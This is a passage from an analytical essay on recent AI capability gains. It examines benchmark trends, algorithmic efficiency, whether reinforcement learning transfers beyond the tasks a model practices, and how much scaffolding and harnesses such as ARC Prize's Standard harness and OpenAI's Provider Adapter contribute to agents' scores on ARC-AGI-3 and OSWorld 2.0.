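The intervals for the last two models overlap almost completely, so the lead of less than a point is meaningless. No other model on the list had beaten Fable 5 by the start of September. That is only a slight pause, since o1 also held the top score for more than three months, and OpenAI's Astra came out too late to include in this edition.

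The index showed no immediate slowdown, but Ord had allowed for another jump or two. The index also doesn't separate better training from longer thinking, which is the distinction he cares about.

The index also doesn't show that computing power caused the rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. But within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users could pay for more computing power per answer. We can't determine from the trend alone how much each of these contributed.

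DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same pretrained base and released them within a month of each other. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, the reasoning model, scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gap is more than a year's progress at the rate for models without reasoning. If R1's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as R1-Zero's, DeepSeek got the gain with a few percent of the compute it used for pretraining. The shared base rules out a larger pretraining run as the cause, but R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so the comparison can't separate Ord's two explanations.

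OpenAI's Pro models spend more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 2.1 points higher than plain GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points higher than plain GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about two to two and a half months of progress. The intervals overlap, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The gaps also leave out most of the effect of longer thinking, because the plain versions reason at length too.

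Better methods and data also raise scores. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on their model's scores by using more precise arithmetic, without a longer training run. Worked answers bought from specialists can also improve a model, even if the developer uses no more chips than before.

The pattern of gains is easier to explain by what developers chose to train than by computing power alone. The three measures on which progress sped up lean heavily toward mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. On the fourth, WeirdML, progress followed a single straight line. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. It also warns that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a modest acceleration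 could have gone unnoticed.

### The same ability for less

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing power. These gains matter to the bet on scale because they can substitute for more chips. If better methods halve the computing power needed, the same data center can do twice as much.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

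Because the decline compounds, the same result would cost 25 times less after two years at the low end of the range and 100 times less at the high end. If a difficult job cost $50,000 when an AI system could first do it, it would cost $2,000 or $500 two years later.

Those savings come partly from better algorithms and partly from cheaper chips. If chips alone made each calculation 1.4 times cheaper every year (an invented figure), better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about 3.6 to 7. Some of the savings may also not be real, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

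These savings reduce but don't remove Ord's worry about the cost of longer thinking. By his figures, a GPT-sized step takes about a thousand times as much thinking. If costs fall five to ten times a year, that much thinking would cost what today's amount does in about three to four years. But Epoch measures savings on abilities that models already have, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one only after somebody has built the large one. The first model to reach a new ability may benefit much less.

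Even a good estimate of efficiency wouldn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers use four times as much computing power each year and better methods make each unit four times as effective, for a combined factor of 16. If each doubling adds the same number of points to the index, each source contributes 7 of the 14 points gained that year. Without new chips, the index would probably rise by less than 7 points a year, because researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Khatri and colleagues needed more than 400,000 GPU-hours to learn which parts of one recipe mattered. With no new chips, developers would have to choose between testing ideas and training the next model.

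## Does reinforcement learning carry over to tasks outside the training set?

More reinforcement learning makes models better at the kinds of task they practice, but nobody can build an environment for every job, so the bet depends on skills transferring to other tasks. A model that practices mathematics contests might also get better at writing code, planning deliveries or running a warehouse. If skills transfer that broadly, developers need only enough environments to produce a general ability, as Amodei expects. If models improve only on tasks close to the ones they practice, developers will have to pay for each new skill separately, and many rare jobs will never be worth the cost.

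### New abilities or more frequent ones

One way to study what reinforcement learning adds is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

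and Pass@N is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test. Take an invented test with only two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 82% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has nearly doubled the model's single-attempt success rate. But with 100 attempts, the untrained model usually solves problem B, and the trained model never does.

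Researchers used this comparison to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. If the base model, before reinforcement learning, finds a solution at least once in a thousand attempts, the training may only have made that solution more common. Yang Yue and colleagues raised the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the debate, Yue's group found that trained models outperformed base models when given few attempts but did worse when given many. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training could widen the range of problems a model solves, mostly where the base model had done poorly.

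If Yue's result holds generally, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. But making a rare success common can be as valuable as adding a new ability. A model that gets a tax return right once in a thousand tries is of little use, especially if nobody can tell which try was right.

### Mathematics practice and other tasks

The October 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues compared scaling laws also has the most detailed evidence on transfer. The Berkeley researchers trained two openly released models, Qwen3-14B-Base (14 billion weights) and Gemma-3-12B-IT (12 billion), on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Each run had 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The researchers then tested the models on 18 benchmarks,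 14 of them outside mathematics.

These are some of the scores before and after training on mathematics alone, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
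| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six. Gemma was trained on the same problems but improved on only four and got worse on ten. Better mathematics scores were therefore a poor guide to how scores on other benchmarks would change.

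Some of the losses look like changes in how the model responds more than lost ability. In one ToolUse question, the user wants five facts about axolotls. The base Qwen model makes a single correct call to a fact-finding tool and stops. The trained model picks the right tool and makes the same call, but then generates the rest of the conversation and repeats the call, so it fails. Some gains may also reflect a change in style more than in ability. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 11.8 to 53.6. CoQA measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a model can gain a lot just by answering more briefly.

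The researchers also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Imitation raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0, a much larger gain than reinforcement learning produced. But it made Qwen worse on ten of the 14 outside benchmarks and Gemma worse on all 14. Reinforcement learning was the less damaging method for a developer who wants a general model.

The extra coding problems allow a small test of Amodei's claim that breadth produces transfer. The Qwen model trained on both mathematics and coding beat the one trained on mathematics alone on eight of the 11 benchmarks that involve neither subject. This mildly supports Amodei's claim, but it comes from only one run of each kind. The mixed model also did worse on the other three benchmarks, which included following instructions and using tools, two skills an office agent needs.

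### What 1,024 attempts turned up

The Berkeley researchers next gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In nine comparisons between a trained model and its base model on mathematics benchmarks, the trained model had a higher Pass@1 every time but a lower Pass@1024 in seven. Yue's group had found the same pattern.

The mathematics results are less reliable than they look. On AIME 2024, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after mathematics training, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. That test has only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to two questions. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model gained two questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts. One or two correct answers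 in that many attempts are therefore weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

Lucky guesses are much less likely on BoxNet, a set of puzzles in which the model has to write a plan for moving colored boxes to their targets. Training Qwen only on mathematics raised its Pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. With coding problems also in the training set, Pass@1024 reached 67.0%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, because it solved more of the puzzles but was less reliable on those it could already solve.

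In one puzzle, the blue box has to go to a neighboring square before it can go to its target. The base Gemma model failed all 1,024 times, so its true success rate was probably below 0.3%. The trained model succeeded 749 times. A user would see a new ability, whether or not the solution was already somewhere in the base model.

Training can also remove a method that works. One problem in the CodeContests benchmark asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and coding, every program the model wrote for this problem was too slow, although its average success rate on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

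### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from the mathematics-trained one on each of 240 questions, using a language model to group the answers by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

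The 12.7% can include strategies that the base model already uses but that didn't appear in its 16 answers, so it doesn't measure the share that training invented. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The right baseline would be the number of strategies that appear in a second batch of 16 answers from the base model but not in the first.

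The theory that the researchers use to explain their scaling curves also explains how the same training can help one task and harm another. In it, a model picks a strategy before carrying it out, and training changes the odds of each pick. If r(z) is the factor by which training changed the probability of strategy z on a practice problem, its probability on a new problem becomes

P_after(z) ∝ P_before(z) × r(z)^c

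where c measures how much the model's internal features for the two problems overlap. With many practice problems, the factors multiply.

Suppose training raises strategy A from 30% to 90% on a practice problem and cuts strategy B from 70% to 10%. A's probability has tripled and B's has fallen to a seventh. On a new problem that overlaps fully with the first (c = 1), a model that used to pick each strategy half the time will now pick A about 95% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to about 95% if only A works on the new problem, and falls to about 5% if only B works.

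The theory's assumptions imply that a strategy with zero probability before reinforcement learning still has zero probability afterward, so the training never produces a new strategy. The experiments can't confirm this, because no number of samples can show that a probability is exactly zero.

### From 14 billion weights to the frontier

Small models are useful here because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. The Berkeley results show that practice on mathematics can improve planning, but skills don't automatically transfer to other tasks, and a model's average score can rise even when it loses a method that worked. Reinforcement learning neither always widens nor always narrows what these models can do, and there is no obvious reason to expect either rule to hold for larger ones.

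The size of the effects probably won't carry over to larger models and broader training. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's coding model, has about 70 times as many weights as the Qwen model in this study. Laboratories also plan to train on millions of tasks in thousands of environments, many of which involve tools and hundreds of steps, while the Berkeley models were trained on at most 53,000 mathematics and coding problems. In terms of Amodei's comparison with the early GPT models, the training in this study was closer to that of the narrowly trained GPT-1 than to that of GPT-2. The study therefore can't show whether most office skills would improve together once training was broad enough.

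### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Patel argues that models need thousands of attempts from the same starting point, as well as an automatic check. The need for repeated attempts is hardest to meet in business and politics. A founder can't go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered, and Patel says the same of court cases, profitable trading and elections. He asks whether a model that had practiced only on repeatable tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own judgement in the 1948 Texas Senate race, or could have built SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. He says the optimists would answer yes, but he considers the question open.

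His argument explains why developers can't train a model directly on elections, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't get good at them some other way. Johnson didn't rehearse his campaign a thousand times either. Many parts of a campaign, such as reading polls or drafting letters, can be practised repeatedly, so Patel's conclusion holds only if skill at these parts won't add up to political judgement. That is plausible, but the Berkeley experiments are too narrow to support it.

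Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* makes a related argument about the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a practice setting and the real world. Figure, a robotics company, taught robots to walk in simulation, and the skill worked on a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because a small error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality. The essay compares code and mathematics to walking because their rules are exact. Most office work involves other people, and nobody knows how to simulate people accurately.

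Recent gains have reached well beyond code. The best score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as real estate and social work, rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. But in GDPval a model only has to read documents and produce another one. It never has to deal with a client who leaves out an important fact or changes her mind. Developers can have another model play the client during training, but nobody knows how realistic that simulation must be for the skill to carry over to real clients.

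### Computer use as a test

Computer use is a good test of Patel's argument because copied websites let models practice a task repeatedly, which real ones don't allow. He expected rapid progress once coding models could build faithful copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail. People had been building these copies slowly and at great expense.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on copies of this kind. It has 108 tasks and 31 self-hosted websites that stand in for banks, email services and the like. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld, on which Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored 83.5%. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to find the right amount in messy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. This is very close to the work that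 Douglas said models would do reliably by the end of 2026.

According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks. By late November, the highest strict score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard was 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5. Snorkel AI, a research partner on the benchmark, also lists a score of 31.4% for the same model at the same effort setting.

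Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that the published scores come from different releases, with different tasks and grading:

| Model | Who reported the result | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
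| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The clearest comparison is in Anthropic's own report on Opus 5. According to Steel.dev, it gives partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5, a large gain. In November Anthropic also reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. That score can't be compared with the earlier ones because TecAdmin (2026), which repeats it, gives neither the scoring method nor the changes from 2.0.

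We can't tell from these scores whether the gain came from practice on copied websites or from skill that transferred. XLANG Lab released its websites and tasks, so developers could train on them or build similar ones. The test also runs on copies, so a high score doesn't show how well an agent would do on live sites, where layouts change and some sites block bots.

Some indirect evidence supports transfer. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* attributed most failures to agents that forgot a constraint, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Practice on any long task, including coding, might correct these faults, while learning the layout of one expense portal wouldn't. Agents also still need to improve at basic control. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored the steps within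 shorter tasks and found that Opus 5 met 75.7% of the subgoals. Models' errors included misplaced clicks.

Other evidence suggests that agents still depend on someone having solved the task before. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a test on Apple computers in which one agent came with ready-made recipes for common chores. It did far better than a plain agent on tasks that matched a recipe, but had no advantage on the rest. The recipes were part of the scaffolding, so the result doesn't measure what the model learned in training, but it does show how familiar chores can produce a high average.

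A better test would use programs that first appeared after a model's training ended. If Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 by as much on those programs as it did on copies of Slack and Gmail, transfer would be the more likely explanation. If most of the gain disappeared, developers would still have to copy software one program at a time, though coding agents might make that cheap.

### Schulman and Millidge on real work

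In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have changed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still be held back by a gap between those settings and the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalize in practice.

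John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Millidge about the risk. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. He thinks models keep being limited by weak judgement and a poor ability to check their own work, even as they get better at everything else.

In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language account of the discussion, 张 reports Millidge's view that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form before reinforcement learning begins. If so, much of what looks like transfer from reinforcement learning may come from that earlier, broader training. Schulman said that reinforcement learning makes models less varied, so their stories keep reusing the same themes and names. The Berkeley models likewise used fewer strategies per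 question after training.

Schulman's point about weak spots means that uneven transfer can do little to help a model finish a whole job. Suppose a job has ten parts and fails if any part fails. A model that gets each of nine parts right 99% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time will finish the job about 55% of the time, if the parts are independent. Perfecting the first nine would raise that only to 60%. If the tenth part is knowing when to ask the client a question, more practice at the other nine will barely help unless some of it carries over to that skill.

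## How much do tools and scaffolding add?

Developers can sometimes fix a weakness in an agent without retraining the model. If a model doesn't check its sums, for example, the software around it, called scaffolding, can make it check. Since the industry's bet includes scaffolding, it matters how much of a new system's success comes from the scaffolding and how much from the model. On some tests, changing the scaffolding has raised a model's score by as much as a new generation of models would.

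### One task, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the company's travel spending in March, in pounds, and points to a folder of 300 receipts. A language model only produces text, so the scaffolding has to carry out everything the model decides to do:

1. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model plans to read the receipts, convert foreign amounts and add everything up.
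2. The model calls a tool by writing a command in an agreed format, and the scaffolding runs the command.
3. The scaffolding puts the output into the context window. The model reads that the program found amounts on 288 receipts.
4. The model, or a rule in the scaffolding, checks this against the number of files. Twelve receipts are missing.
5. The model retries those 12, which are photographs, with a program that reads text from images.
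6. The record of commands and outputs has grown long, so the scaffolding asks the model to shorten it to the total so far and the work that remains.
7. The model continues from the short version until it has an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Scaffolding can raise a score by letting the model use ability it already has. The model here knows how to add up receipts, but it would lose its place if the software deleted the oldest part of the record. Scaffolding can also add ability from outside, such as exact arithmetic from a calculator or exchange rates from a search engine. It can also contain the designers' solution to the test. If a programmer knows that one airline in the test folder prints the tax before the fare, and writes a rule for that airline, the score will rise but the agent will be no better with anyone else's receipts.

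Testing a harness on a new task can reveal that its designers wrote the solution into it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness to play small puzzle games. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Other scaffolding makes a large practical difference without solving the task itself. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the robotics group Robocurve asked OpenAI's Astra model to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. With the original controls, Astra needed a new model response for each command. New controls let it send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the average processing cost of an attempt fell from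 $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, but a thirteenfold fall in cost is unlikely to be luck. Robocurve developed the new tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so present methods also helped to build the scaffolding.

### A game without instructions

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its co-founder François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test as a collection of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use these ghosts to hold switches open.

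Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require players to combine what they have learned. The designers used no words or cultural symbols and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the test. Untrained people solved all the games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the formula for a level as

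S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where h is the human number of actions and a is the agent's. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Later levels have more weight, so in a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21. An agent that clears only the first level at human speed therefore scores less than 5%.

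The foundation has changed some scoring details since March, including how it chooses the human baseline and whether beating it earns a bonus. Small differences between old and new scores therefore mean little, but the overall rise is far too large for these changes to explain. In March every leading model scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

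In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model came out. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and compacts long conversations, replacing them with shorter versions.

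ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that the foundation keeps unpublished:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

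The widely cited scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, but the two runs used different levels of reasoning effort. With both at maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by about 36 points and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332, so the gain did not come from using more computing power.

The adapter still added 61.5 points with Astra's reasoning switched off, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. So much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles the long conversation. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that thinks privately writes less in its notes and then loses those thoughts, but ARC Prize's results can't confirm that.

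OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Bigio and Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the version in use at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the model's reasoning was kept and long conversations were compacted instead, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI argues that its settings give a fairer measure because customers use the same ones.

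ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. It also can't see what is in the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. But Chollet does not regard the adapter as cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

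OpenAI has the better argument about what the model can do. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that deletes a model's thoughts gives it a handicap they didn't have. The Standard harness is also scaffolding, which means the 62.7% score doesn't measure the model alone. Because the bet on present methods includes scaffolding, the 99.9% score is a legitimate result for that bet.

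ARC Prize has the better argument about progress between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made this mistake and acknowledged it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

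The choice of harness can change which company is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. If those figures are right, OpenAI leads by about two points with an adapter, and Anthropic leads by about 11 with the Standard harness.

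ARC Prize doesn't claim that any of Astra's scores makes it AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Within those limits, Astra's result is impressive. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

### A complete record and a way to search it

Outside developers have shown that older models could also do much better at these games. Fox and colleagues at Duke University started with ordinary coding agents, which could already write notes and run programs. They added a file in which the software recorded every action, the plan behind it and the resulting board, and the agent could search this file with code. A summary would take less space, but it might leave out a detail that turns out to matter only 200 moves later.

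In one game, which the designers hadn't explained to it, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules it had inferred. It replayed its recorded moves through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and revised a rule where they differed.

The record added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for each of the three main models, with an average of 18. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% on the public games with the record, which implies that it scored between 21% and 27% as a coding agent without it. In March, the same model had scored 0.25% in ARC Prize's official test. The official test used different games, and the public games may be easier, so not all of that difference comes from the scaffolding. Even so, the model had a good deal of relevant ability that its official score did not show.

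A rival harness called WorldModeler gave the agent much more guidance. It had a prompt of about 600 lines that told the agent to build and update a simulator, plus helper programs and two assistant agents, and it scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Fox and colleagues' harness scored 41.2% with a prompt of about 30 lines and less than a fifth as many tokens. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on detailed instructions for this kind of game.

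The same approach worked on NetHack, a dungeon game with very different rules, where it raised scores to as much as 2.2 times those of the plain coding agent. This is good evidence that the record brings out or extends a model's ability and doesn't just encode a solution to ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ability still comes from outside the model, because Python runs the simulations exactly. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

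When ARC Prize tried Astra in this harness, the model wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. Designers used to write that kind of solver in advance. If models can write one when they need it, hand-built scaffolding will matter less, although they will still need somewhere to run the code.

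Companies have claimed larger gains from their own harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The Next Web says Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize's results list only the 30.16% score. A company that can practice on public games can adjust its harness until the model clears all of them, so these claims would be much more convincing if ARC Prize reproduced the results on unpublished games.

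### Special systems and general models

Harness builders often lose their lead quickly. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, consists of static puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles with a harness built around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The harness had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran it, corrected its errors and combined the results of several runs.

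Early in 2026 a system by the developer Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. In July GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

This pattern arises partly because developers build good ideas from scaffolding into their models. Researchers once had to prompt models to write out their reasoning step by step, but developers later trained models to do so without prompting. So when a general model overtakes a specialized system, its success may come partly from that system's ideas.

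The general models may also have been trained on puzzles like those in the test. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right names for the colors in ARC puzzles, although the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. The foundation suspects that leading models were trained on a lot of ARC data, and explains how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the answers. So developers can put a solution to the test into the training data as well as the scaffolding, and it is harder for outsiders to notice in the training data.

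The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well with common game mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this is consistent with training on that genre of game. The results don't show what Anthropic trained on, but they are a reason to discount the jump to 30% somewhat.

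Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, show a similar change but are harder to interpret. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that organizes models to work on mathematics, scored 48% in May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June with Epoch AI's standard scaffolding. In September, Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

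Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the May and June results, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the corrections. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set, and OpenAI had released it before Google reported its 48%. Either a general model was already ahead of Google's specialized system, the co-mathematician, or the corrections raised scores a lot. Running the co-mathematician on the corrected set would show which explanation is right.

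Specialized systems can still be cheaper than general models. The foundation's annual contest strictly limits computing power, and the winning programs run offline. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A company with one narrow task may do better with such a program than with a general model, even though its success is little evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

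### Dividing the credit

When a new model and new scaffolding arrive together, it is tempting to ask what percentage of the gain belongs to each. There may be no single answer. Take these invented scores:

| | Plain | With scaffolding | Gain from scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| New model | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Gain from the new model | 40 | 60 | |

The score rises by 80 points in total, from 10 to 90. The new model adds 40 points without scaffolding and 60 with it, while the scaffolding adds 20 points to the old model's score and 40 to the new one's. The model alone therefore adds 40 points and the scaffolding alone adds 20, and the remaining 20 appear only when a developer uses both. For instance, the old model might write programs too faulty to be much use, so it gains little from a tool that runs them.

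Splitting the shared 20 points equally would credit the model with 50 points and the scaffolding with 30. That rule can be convenient, but researchers can't use it to predict what will happen if a developer removes either one. For that, they need all four scores from the same tasks.

Public results rarely include all four. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's better settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 36 for Astra, but the Sol scores come from public games and the Astra scores from unpublished ones. Fox and colleagues tested several models on the same games, and their record added a similar number of points to each, so the gain from scaffolding depended little on the model.

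A test that is too easy can hide the model's contribution. By Faisal's figures, the Standard score rose by 7.6 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapter score rose by only 0.1 points because it was already almost perfect. The newer model might be much better at exploring unfamiliar games, but the adapter scores would look the same either way.

### Scaffolding measured in training compute

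In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains in a paper called *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If P(C) is the plain model's score after training with computing power C, and scaffolding raises that score to Q, then the gain g satisfies

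P(gC) = Q.

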